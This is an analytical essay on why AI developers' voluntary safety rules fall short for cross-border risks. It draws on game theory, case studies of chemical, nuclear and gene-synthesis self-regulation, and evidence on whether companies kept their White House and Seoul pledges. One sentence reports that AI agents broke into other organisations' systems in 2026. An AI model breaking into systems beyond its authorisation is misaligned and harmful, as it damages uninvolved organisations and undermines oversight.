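# Limits of self-regulation by AI developers for cross-border risks, and the case for some international cooperation

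## Self-regulation, cross-border risk and the gap between them

Self-regulation in artificial intelligence (AI) means that the companies that build AI systems write and enforce their own safety rules, alone or as an industry, without being legally required to. The rules cover how a company tests a new model, which test results would make it add safeguards, and when it would hold the model back. Companies usually set them out in a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. It also found that most risk management in the field was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

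A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds one. Few countries host a frontier developer. Even by the looser standard of "notable" models, the United States produced 64.5% of the 2024 total and China 24.2%. The people who use these models, and those whom a failure could hurt, live almost everywhere. A cross-border risk is a risk created in one country whose harm can fall largely on people in others. If a Californian company's model helped a criminal gang shut down hospitals in Brazil, the company would have decided on the safeguards in California, but most of the damage would occur in Brazil.

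Self-regulation is one of three kinds of rule, alongside national law and international agreements. National law binds companies whether they agree or not, because a state can inspect, fine and prosecute within its territory. An international agreement binds only the governments that choose to join. In *Critical Factors for Providing Transnational Public Goods*, Scott Barrett (2006) traces most of the difficulty of international cooperation to this difference: a state can compel its citizens to pay taxes or cut pollution, but no authority can compel states, so an agreement has to give each of them a reason to keep it. A company's promise to a government still counts as self-regulation if there is no legal penalty for breaking it.

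### The case for self-regulation

Developers know better than anyone else what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how it did in internal tests, and they leave much of this unpublished. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, and that training a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most independent researchers can't afford to replicate one. An official who drafts a rule without this information may well regulate the wrong thing.

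Companies can also move faster than legislatures. The best systems improve from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Some existing rules, for example, attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve results by using more computing power when the model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. A company can correct such a flaw in its own policy without waiting for a parliament. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark gave both reasons, speed and developers' better information, when they warned in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) that conventional regulation might work less well for AI than for other products.

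Reputation also gives companies a reason to make their products safe. Nobody would pay much for a car without working brakes, as the same three authors observe, and a company that sells dangerous software can expect to lose customers. A bad enough accident damages trust in a whole industry, which gives competitors a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident, for example, American nuclear operators founded a private inspectorate. Defenders of self-regulation can also point to the faults of government regulation. A law passed on thin evidence may lock in measures that do not work. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, suggests that large companies that ask for regulation do so at least partly in the hope that friendly rules will burden their competitors.

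This is a good case for letting developers write the first version of most rules and making them help write the rest. It is a weaker guide to what they will do when a precaution costs them more than it returns. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) attributes the problem to companies' incentives. Speed and market share benefit the company, whereas the capacity to absorb a shock benefits everybody, so companies spend too little on it. They also have a motive to keep their commitments vague, since a precise trigger limits what managers can do later. Reputation helps only as far as customers can see a danger and blame the right firm for it.

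AI companies can take less care than the people at risk would want for four reasons: the harm may fall on people abroad, rivals may put pressure on them, some developers may not have made the commitments that others have, and information or authority may be missing across borders. These problems call for different remedies, and national law can do much to address some of them.

### Costs that fall abroad

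An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people who did not decide on it. Suppose a precaution would cut the expected worldwide loss from an AI system by $1bn. The developer bears 5% of that loss, through lawsuits, lost sales and a damaged reputation. Its home country, including the developer, bears 30%, and the rest of the world bears 70%.

| Who decides | Loss avoided | Worth a cost of $200m? | Worth a cost of $400m? |
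|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | $50m | No | No |
| The home country, firm included | $300m | Yes | No |
| The world | $1,000m | Yes | Yes |

If the safeguard costs $200m, the firm refuses to pay for it, but a regulator who cares only about the home country would overrule the firm. National law is enough in this case, and foreigners get $700m of protection without having to negotiate. If the safeguard costs $400m, the regulator would refuse too, even though the world as a whole would be $600m better off with it. There is a case for cooperation between governments only at the higher cost.

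There are two ways to strike that bargain. Other countries could contribute to the cost, and any contribution between $100m and $700m leaves both sides better off. Or two countries could trade precautions. If each hosts such a firm, and each bears 30% of the losses that the other's firm may cause, then each gains $600m in safety for the $400m it spends when both require the precaution. But each would do better still by letting the other go first and then doing nothing, since it would get $300m of protection for free. So the bargain needs to make each country's effort depend on the other's. With two countries that can be fairly simple. Barrett's 2006 chapter gives the example of the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes under an agreement that takes effect only if both ratify it, and that each follows only as long as the other does. With many countries, the punishers hurt themselves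 more when they withdraw their own effort to punish a single defector, so the threat loses credibility.

The figures in the table are invented, and nobody can estimate the expected loss from a frontier model with confidence. A real government would also weigh jobs, tax revenue and military advantage against that loss, which could lead it to reject even the cheaper precaution. Liability law could have the opposite effect. If victims could reliably recover their losses, the firm's 5% share would rise, and above 20% it would take the $200m precaution without being required to. Bengio and colleagues doubt whether existing liability law can do this for AI, because harms are hard to trace to a design choice and developers, application builders and users share responsibility.

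A country can have a strong self-interest in reducing a cross-border risk but be unable to reduce it much alone. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the effects of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to cut the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. If the United States alone had applied the treaty's terms, its benefits would have been 65 times its costs, but ozone depletion by 2100 would still have reached 49%, compared with 50% if no country had imposed controls. With the treaty in force, the agency estimated depletion of 1.2%.

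### Pressure from rivals

A firm that is willing to take a precaution may still drop it for fear that a competitor won't take it. In the table below, two firms each choose between being careful and cutting corners. The first number in each cell is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, *x* |
| A cuts corners | *x*, 0 | 1, 1 |

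The outcome depends on *x*, the reward for cutting corners while the rival is careful. If *x* is 4, each firm does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival and 1 instead of 0 against a careless one. Both firms therefore cut corners and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999) calls decentralisation "fatal to the collective good" when the players meet only once and nobody can enforce a bargain.

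If *x* is 2, the same table describes an assurance game. Each firm now does best by matching the other's level of care, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. A firm that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* can expect 3*p* from being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from cutting corners, so it does better by being careful if *p* exceeds one half. Firms in this position need trustworthy information about each other and very little compulsion. Such information doesn't help firms in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by cutting corners even when it knows its rival will be careful.

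The five conditions favourable to cooperation in the OpenAI paper correspond closely to the numbers in this table. High trust raises *p*. A larger shared upside raises the 3, and a worse shared downside lowers the 1. Low exposure means that a careful firm loses less to a careless rival, which raises the 0. Low advantage means a smaller *x*. Standards that a product must meet before sale can reduce exposure. For example, electronics manufacturers had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a competitor elsewhere who kept using it did them little harm.

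A state can change the payoffs in the table by penalizing firms that cut corners. With *x* at 4, any penalty worth more than 1 makes care the better choice whatever the other firm does, so national law can end the dilemma if both firms answer to the same government. If they answer to different governments, the governments face a similar dilemma, because each can fine only its own firm and may fear handing the market to the other. Bengio and colleagues write that countries that treat AI as a strategic asset may hold back from safety measures that slow development, particularly when they believe that others are not taking comparable ones. Just Security similarly observes that most states worry more about driving innovation elsewhere than about regulating too little.

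Whether frontier developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game remains unsettled, and the answer may differ from one precaution to the next. Security against model theft protects the firm that pays for it, for example, while a six-month delay benefits the firm's rivals. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, repeated dealings can sustain cooperation under certain conditions. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) takes three from standard game theory and argues that AI development fails them. The players must care enough about the future and be able to see what the others do, and the game must have no known last round. Dasdan's working paper is preliminary, and its main empirical support is the escalation of drone warfare between Russia and Ukraine, which is weak evidence of how software companies treat one another. Experiments on climate cooperation, which Mengesha cites, bear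 more directly on the point about expectations. When players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, as frontier developers do not, their joint investment in avoiding it collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

### Developers outside the promise

Suppose ten developers work independently, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. If one of the ten is careless and has a yearly chance of 10%, the total rises to 1 − (0.9 × 0.999⁹), or about 10.8%. Making the other nine perfectly safe would reduce the total only to 10%, while bringing the careless developer up to their original standard would reduce it to about 1%.

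The size of a risk like this depends mainly on the least careful participant, which makes it a weakest-link risk. Voluntary promises suit it badly because the companies most willing to sign are likely to be the ones that least need to. The arithmetic assumes that developers fail independently of one another. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to doubt this, including that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities. If each developer's odds of failure stayed the same, shared faults would make a year with at least one disaster somewhat less likely, but a year with several disasters more likely.

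National law binds every developer within the country, including those that made no voluntary commitments. It binds a developer abroad only through what that developer sells or does inside the country, and a strict law may lead a firm to relocate. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, add to the difficulty because people with no connection to the developer can remove its safeguards. Drug resistance is a close parallel in public health. Careless prescribing in any one country can breed resistant strains that travellers carry to all the others, and no country can keep them out by prescribing well at home. Barrett's 2006 chapter considers how countries respond to the threat of bioterrorism. A country that receives only a fraction of the benefit of prevention, and cannot count on others to prevent an attack, will tend to spend on limiting the damage,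 for instance by stockpiling vaccine. The same reasoning would lead a country with no frontier developer of its own to spend on defending its networks.

### Missing information or authority across borders

Even governments with every reason to act may not know what has happened, or may have no power over the people who know. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and other countries lost time they could have used to protect themselves. The International Health Regulations then required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China broke no rule by staying silent.

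In AI, a company usually holds the evidence. If an AI system damages a hospital abroad, the records that would explain the incident are on the developer's servers, under the law of the developer's country. The hospital's government cannot order their release, and the developer's government, which can, may not know that anything is wrong. This became a practical problem in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Many governments would also struggle to use the evidence if they had it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. Even without competition or selfishness, two governments that trusted each other completely would need to know whom to contact.

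### What different problems demand of states

Economists treat safety from a shared danger as a global public good because every country benefits from it, including those that contributed nothing. Each country therefore has an incentive to leave the work to others, but the strength of that incentive depends on the kind of good. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) distinguishes five kinds. The book is not about AI, and the last column below extends its types to AI by analogy.

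| Type | What it demands of states | Example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | One capable state, or a few, do the work | Deflecting an asteroid | A reliable test for dangerous capabilities |
| Weakest link | Every state takes part | Eradicating polio | Raising the standards of the least careful developers |
| Aggregate effort | Enough states contribute to a worldwide total | Slowing climate change | Repairing vulnerable software |
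| Mutual restraint | States agree on what not to do, and enforce it | Banning ozone-destroying chemicals | Limits on development |
| Coordination | States settle on a common standard | A shared language for air traffic control | Common categories for reporting incidents |

The types overlap. Protecting the ozone layer, for example, depends both on many countries' combined efforts and on each country not cheating. Even so, the typology implies that no single institution would suit every AI risk. A government that wants better tests can pay for them immediately and publish the results. Common incident categories have to be negotiated, though once they exist nobody gains much by departing from them. Restraint needs an enforcement mechanism. A weakest-link problem requires every country to take part, including reluctant and poor ones, which may mean paying them.

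Governments can underfund a shared effort even when its benefits far exceed its cost. Smallpox eradication cost about $98m in international assistance and saved the world roughly $1.35bn a year. The last countries with the disease also had strong reasons of their own to eliminate it. Yet voluntary contributions were small and slow to arrive. Barrett judges that this was mainly because governments had not understood how much they would gain.

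In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) finds two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases failed because of their design, since Montreal threatened outsiders with trade sanctions while Kyoto left more than 150 countries free to do nothing. Anomaly replies that ozone-destroying chemicals also had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. By that reasoning, states should find it far easier to agree on reporting AI incidents than on slowing AI development, which has no cheap substitute either. Second, Anomaly objects that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good to cover bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, even though many people do not want those bans. The framework fits outcomes that nearly everyone recognises as beneficial, whatever their moral views. Preventing an AI system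 from attacking hospitals is such an outcome, but slowing AI research may not be, since people who expect great benefits from the technology would count the delay as a loss.

### Minimal cooperation

Bengio and colleagues name four things that countries find harder to handle without strong international coordination: cross-border externalities, firms that relocate to escape strict rules, the uneven capacity of governments, and incompatible national standards that split markets or weaken safety measures. They also describe the drawbacks of coordination. It constrains national sovereignty, and it reduces regulatory experimentation, so the world learns less about which rules work. It also leaves countries less room to fit rules to their own economies and institutions. Negotiations among governments with different priorities can drag on, which is a serious problem when the technology changes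 every few months. Their report recommends no policy and leaves open where coordination is required and in what form.

These drawbacks are a reason to ask governments for no more cooperation than is needed. Minimal cooperation here means the least that governments must agree on to close one of the four gaps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the compatible view that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere, but does require attention to the gaps left by development and use across borders.

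The minimum cooperation needed depends on the gap. Where costs fall abroad, the countries that benefit need to contribute, or both sides need matching requirements. Where rivals put pressure on each other in an assurance game, it may be enough for each side to see that the other is taking care, for example through independent evaluation, in which people the developer does not control test its model. Mengesha thinks transparency could improve coordination a good deal even without legal commitment. In a prisoner's dilemma, the parties also need penalties and verification, meaning that others check whether each party keeps the agreement. Developers outside the promise can be covered only if the governments that host them join in, or if enough large markets set the same conditions of entry. Where information is missing, governments need at least notification (a duty or promise to tell another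 government about an incident that may affect it) and an incident channel (a standing line between governments for such reports).

Some critics want much more cooperation. Just Security proposes an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy, arguing that industry self-restraint will not preserve prohibitions on the most dangerous systems and that consistent enforcement needs some global coordination. The definition of minimal cooperation leaves room for such an agency, because the minimum is the weakest arrangement that would hold. Two ministries can set up an incident channel quickly, but a limit on development that every party would benefit from secretly breaking may need inspectors inside the data centres of rival powers.

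## How chemical, nuclear and gene-synthesis companies policed themselves

Chemical, nuclear-power and gene-synthesis companies all wrote safety rules for themselves, and in each industry one company's failure could hurt people who had never dealt with it. The resulting programmes differed in who inspected members and what happened to those that didn't meet the rules. Researchers have studied the chemical programme most closely, because many firms stayed outside it and can be used for comparison. The nuclear programme has a better reputation, but its effect is harder to measure.

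### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984, a leak at the American company Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association of the US chemical industry, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which it adopted in 1988 and its members ratified in October 1989. Companies wanted to repair the industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies, so no firm could restore its reputation alone.

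Every member of the association had to take part in the programme, whose six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no emissions limits. A company could meet the duty to reduce waste by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but never did, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

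King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, using emissions the plants reported to the US government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured its performance by the difference between its actual and predicted emissions.

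Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to join. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement, and it was not statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but members deserve little of the credit. After 1990, non-members increased their yearly rate of reduction by about 11 percentage points and members by less than 2. One possible explanation is that the programme directed outside pressure towards firms that had not joined.

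Comparing firms in a self-regulation programme with firms outside it can mislead, because firms choose whether to join. The programme will look less effective than it is if firms that find pollution hard to cut join to get help, and more effective if firms that were going to clean up anyway join for the publicity. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addresses this by using influences that affected a firm's decision to join but had no direct effect on the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, including its plant in Louisiana. Any change in Louisiana would then be due to membership. The method fails if lessons from New Jersey make it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

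An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year at the time.

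King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme might have this effect because membership makes firms look alike to outsiders and gives each of them a defence if something goes wrong, which can reduce the pressure to improve. Regulators may also have put less pressure on members. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that participants had fewer planned government inspections than other firms, and possibly more lenient ones.

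The programme's record on accidents is better. A study by the same two researchers as the 2013 pollution estimates covered 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. Simply matching members with similar non-members gave a lower estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A difference between accidents and pollution is to be expected, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

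The association eventually brought in outside auditors. It announced the change in 2002, launched it in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). About 1,200 facilities now undergo these audits, by the American Chemistry Council's own count. In the finished paper of the same title, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared the change in emissions after 2005 at members' plants and other plants, 821 in total, and found no discernible effect of the audits. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

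These results don't prove that auditing is useless. By 2002, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so the auditors may have had less left to improve. The auditors also checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but the company chose the goals itself.

### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a minor cooling fault. American support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after the accident. In December, the country's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a presidential commission. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* gives the standard explanation of their motives. A serious accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and the government against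 every plant, so each operator had a stake in how the others behaved. An older US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document on INPO's work gives the same reason for the utilities' willingness to accept pressure from an outside body.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to each plant to compare its work with standards the industry has agreed on. Gallier (2026) interviewed an INPO executive about this process in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. The institute has 300 staff and borrows about 60 more people from the industry. When reviewers find a serious enough shortfall, they document it and its causes, then work with the plant until the plant has fixed it. Between visits, INPO collects operating data from all plants and sorts them into four categories by how much attention they need. In January 2026, just under 70% of plants were in the category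 needing the least attention, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030.

After evaluating a plant, INPO gives it a score from 1 (the best) to 4 but does not publish the score. Secrecy may make staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is strict. The utilities fund INPO and their chief executives sit on its board, so the executives oversee the body that evaluates their own plants. This could easily have led to lenient reviews.

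Insurance is one of two outside pressures that work against that. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, all reactor operators contribute to compensation when an accident costs more than the responsible plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory. He is scathing about the regulator, the NRC, and credits this arrangement instead with improving safety.

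King and Lenox give more weight to the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because INPO rarely had to call on it, but every operator knew that it could. The NRC also relies on INPO to accredit the training programmes that federal rules require. Three of the five members of each accrediting panel come from outside the nuclear utilities, and the NRC reviews the process every year.

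The industry says American nuclear plants have become safer and more reliable since 1979. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's lobby group, NEI, reports consistent improvement over 20 years and credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO. INPO told Gallier that the industry had beaten its yearly targets for reducing the events that can lead to serious accidents. But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, despite years of review by INPO and the NRC.

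Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every firm joins such a programme at once, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Rees's case for INPO therefore depends on a close study of how the institution worked, without a statistical test like the one Responsible Care failed on pollution.

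### Gene synthesis: screening in a world market

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, mostly for ordinary laboratories, but a few sequences could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In 2009 several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen customers and the sequences they order. If an order raises concern, trained staff review it, and the company may ask for more information or refuse the sale.

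Screening costs money and can delay delivery. Suppose a member earns $8 on a $100 order before screening, and screening costs $3. A competitor abroad that does not screen can cut its price by $3 and still earn as much as the member. If buyers are sensitive to price, the member loses honest customers as well as dangerous ones. Its screening also does less good when a supplier that does not screen is willing to take the order, which makes this a weakest-link risk.

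The consortium has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. That is impressive for a voluntary group, but the figure is the consortium's own and covers capacity rather than orders. A pandemic that began with an order filled by a non-member would be just as dangerous. The members' screening is also hard to evaluate, because attempts at misuse are presumably rare and companies have good reasons to keep refusals confidential.

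Governments at first only gave advice. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010, then in 2024 published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen orders. An executive order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace that framework. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose legal duties on suppliers.

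A funding condition gives a firm that has stayed outside a financial reason to run the $3 check. Any supplier that skips it, American or foreign, would now lose every customer with a federal grant. The United States can therefore influence some companies abroad without a treaty, but it has much less influence over suppliers that sell mainly to private buyers or in countries without such a rule.

### Conditions for success

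Five conditions help to account for the differences between these programmes.

| Condition | Chemicals, before outside audits | US nuclear power | Gene synthesis | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | No | Yes | Fairly few | Yes, for now |
| Shared reputation | Yes | Yes, very strongly | Yes | Probably |
| Inspection by others | No | Yes | Limited | Limited |
| Sanction | Expulsion, never used | Trouble with insurance, or referral to the regulator | Exclusion, and possible loss of publicly funded customers | None shared by the industry |
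| State behind the rules | Not for the code itself | Yes | Partly | Varies by country |

A shared reputation led chemical companies to start a programme but not to cut pollution faster than their competitors, so it is not enough by itself. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems that arise because the harm is collective: poor performers may join to hide among the good ones (adverse selection), members may relax once they are inside (moral hazard), and firms may leave the effort to others (free riding). Inspectors can expose poor performers, but experience with certification suggests that they need a substantive standard to inspect against. Someone must also be able to penalise the failures they find.

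The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, drawing on King's research, lists similar requirements: pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, impartial checks, and a forum where members can revise the rules. Such a forum would matter a great deal in AI, where a test can go out of date within months.

Comparing three industries is not enough to tell which condition matters most, because nuclear power differs from chemicals in nearly all of them at once. The table also leaves out a difference that King and Lenox note, which is that government regulation reduced competition between nuclear operators. A utility that spent more on safety was therefore much less likely to lose customers to a careless one. This gave nuclear power a large advantage over the chemical and AI industries, and no industry body could create that advantage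 by writing a better code.

### Could AI have its own INPO?

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Bill Reilly, one of the commission's chairmen, insisted that such a body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters, applies this approach to AI in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Frontier developers would evaluate one another's models before release, share safety information securely, agree on capabilities that none of them would build, and let independent auditors check compliance, with the state enforcing the rules in the background. He notes that some industry leaders are open to related ideas. Elon Musk has suggested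 peer review of advanced models before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body like the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

A strength of the proposal is that competitors, who have the knowledge to spot a failure and a reason to care about it, would inspect each other. AI developers' pledges to governments generally lack this check. Bhardwaj acknowledges that such a body could become a cartel or a publicity exercise, and thinks it would work only within a wider system of transparency and public authority.

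Nuclear reactors are unusually easy to police. A reactor can't move abroad to escape its regulator, and when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission orders a shutdown, the danger from its operation largely ends. A trained AI model is a file, so closing the developer's data centre won't disable a copy that someone has stolen or published. Inspectors can also count nuclear fuel and walk through a power station, whereas a developer may be using models internally that outsiders don't know about. There is also no settled way to measure whether a frontier model is safe, so an AI inspectorate would have to develop much of its standard while already carrying out inspections.

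Commercial secrecy is already making INPO's work harder. Gallier asked whether competition between start-ups designing new types of reactor was complicating the institute's relations with them. The INPO executive replied that the start-ups understandably wanted to protect their intellectual property, and that INPO was drafting confidentiality agreements so that it could talk to some of them. It has had little contact with others. AI developers resemble these start-ups more than they resemble the established utilities.

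After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to extend peer review to other countries. Through WANO's Atlanta centre, INPO works with plants in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, as well as some in China. It does this partly because poor performance anywhere could hurt the plants it is responsible for. Competing AI companies in different countries could in principle inspect one another in the same way, without waiting for a treaty between their governments.

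Inspectors from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) cannot close a plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no authority over a reactor in South Africa, so a WANO team there depends on the operator's cooperation and on the South African regulator. Political conflict can also change which operators work together. Several utilities moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre because of Russia's war in Ukraine. An AI inspectorate that included Chinese and American companies would face at least as much suspicion, because the companies would be showing rivals a technology that governments consider strategic.

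Insurance might supply the missing sanction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) begins with the standard objection that companies have less reason to be careful if they can pass their losses to an insurer. Insurers can counter this by charging risky clients more, leaving them with part of each loss, auditing them, or refusing to cover them. Insurance improves safety only if these measures outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages.

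Insurers have the most room to encourage safety when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. Suppose a developer is worth $50bn and has a 1% yearly chance of causing $500bn in damage. The expected damage is $5bn a year, but the developer can lose no more than its $50bn, so its own expected loss is only $500m a year. If the law required it to insure against the full damage, a fair premium would be about $5bn a year, and halving the risk would save it $2.5bn a year. However, insurers may not have enough capital to provide that much cover, and they have almost no data from which to estimate the 1%.

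Trout wants governments to require insurance for catastrophic risks in a way that encourages AI developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they own together. Each developer would then have a financial stake in the others' safety, much as reactor operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. He does not expect the market to produce such an insurer unaided. The mandate would bar developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

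The plan depends on national law. A government has to require developers to insure, and courts have to make them pay for the harm they cause, including harm to people abroad. If foreign victims cannot win claims, the premium will not reflect the danger to them. A mutual created under American law would also have no authority over a developer in another country whose government did not require insurance.

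## What AI developers pledged to governments, and what they did

Since 2023, AI developers have made three main sets of safety pledges to governments. They signed commitments at the White House in July 2023, more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. None carries a legal penalty for breaking it.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
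|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 16 at first | 6 |
| Main promise | Test models, protect them from theft, share information on risks | Publish a safety framework | Internal controls, an outside auditor and board oversight |
| Deadline | Immediate | February 2025 | None at signing; dates added in December 2026 |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody | An auditor that each company chooses |
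| Stated penalty | None | None | None |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to share information about dangers with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased weights (a model's trained parameters), and to reward people who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, to publish what their models can and can't do, to research risks to society, and to use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

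According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), in July the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any already released. A company that stayed behind the leader could therefore have released model after model without the promises ever applying. In September the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. The promises were to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect. They stayed in place after the change of president, although the new administration rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies were keeping them.

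Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and answered them for each of the 16 companies using evidence up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers answered all 480 questions separately and agreed on 363, or 76%. They settled the rest with their co-authors, and attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises.

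The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. Scores on individual promises varied even more.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
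| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Join a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for every type of risk in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies have a commercial reason to advertise what their models can do, so the perfect score on that item is weak evidence that the pledge changed their behavior. All 16 also got a point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. The highest average for any of the eight promises was 92%, for marking AI-generated sound and images. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they could pass without doing anything, and the other half averaged 84%.

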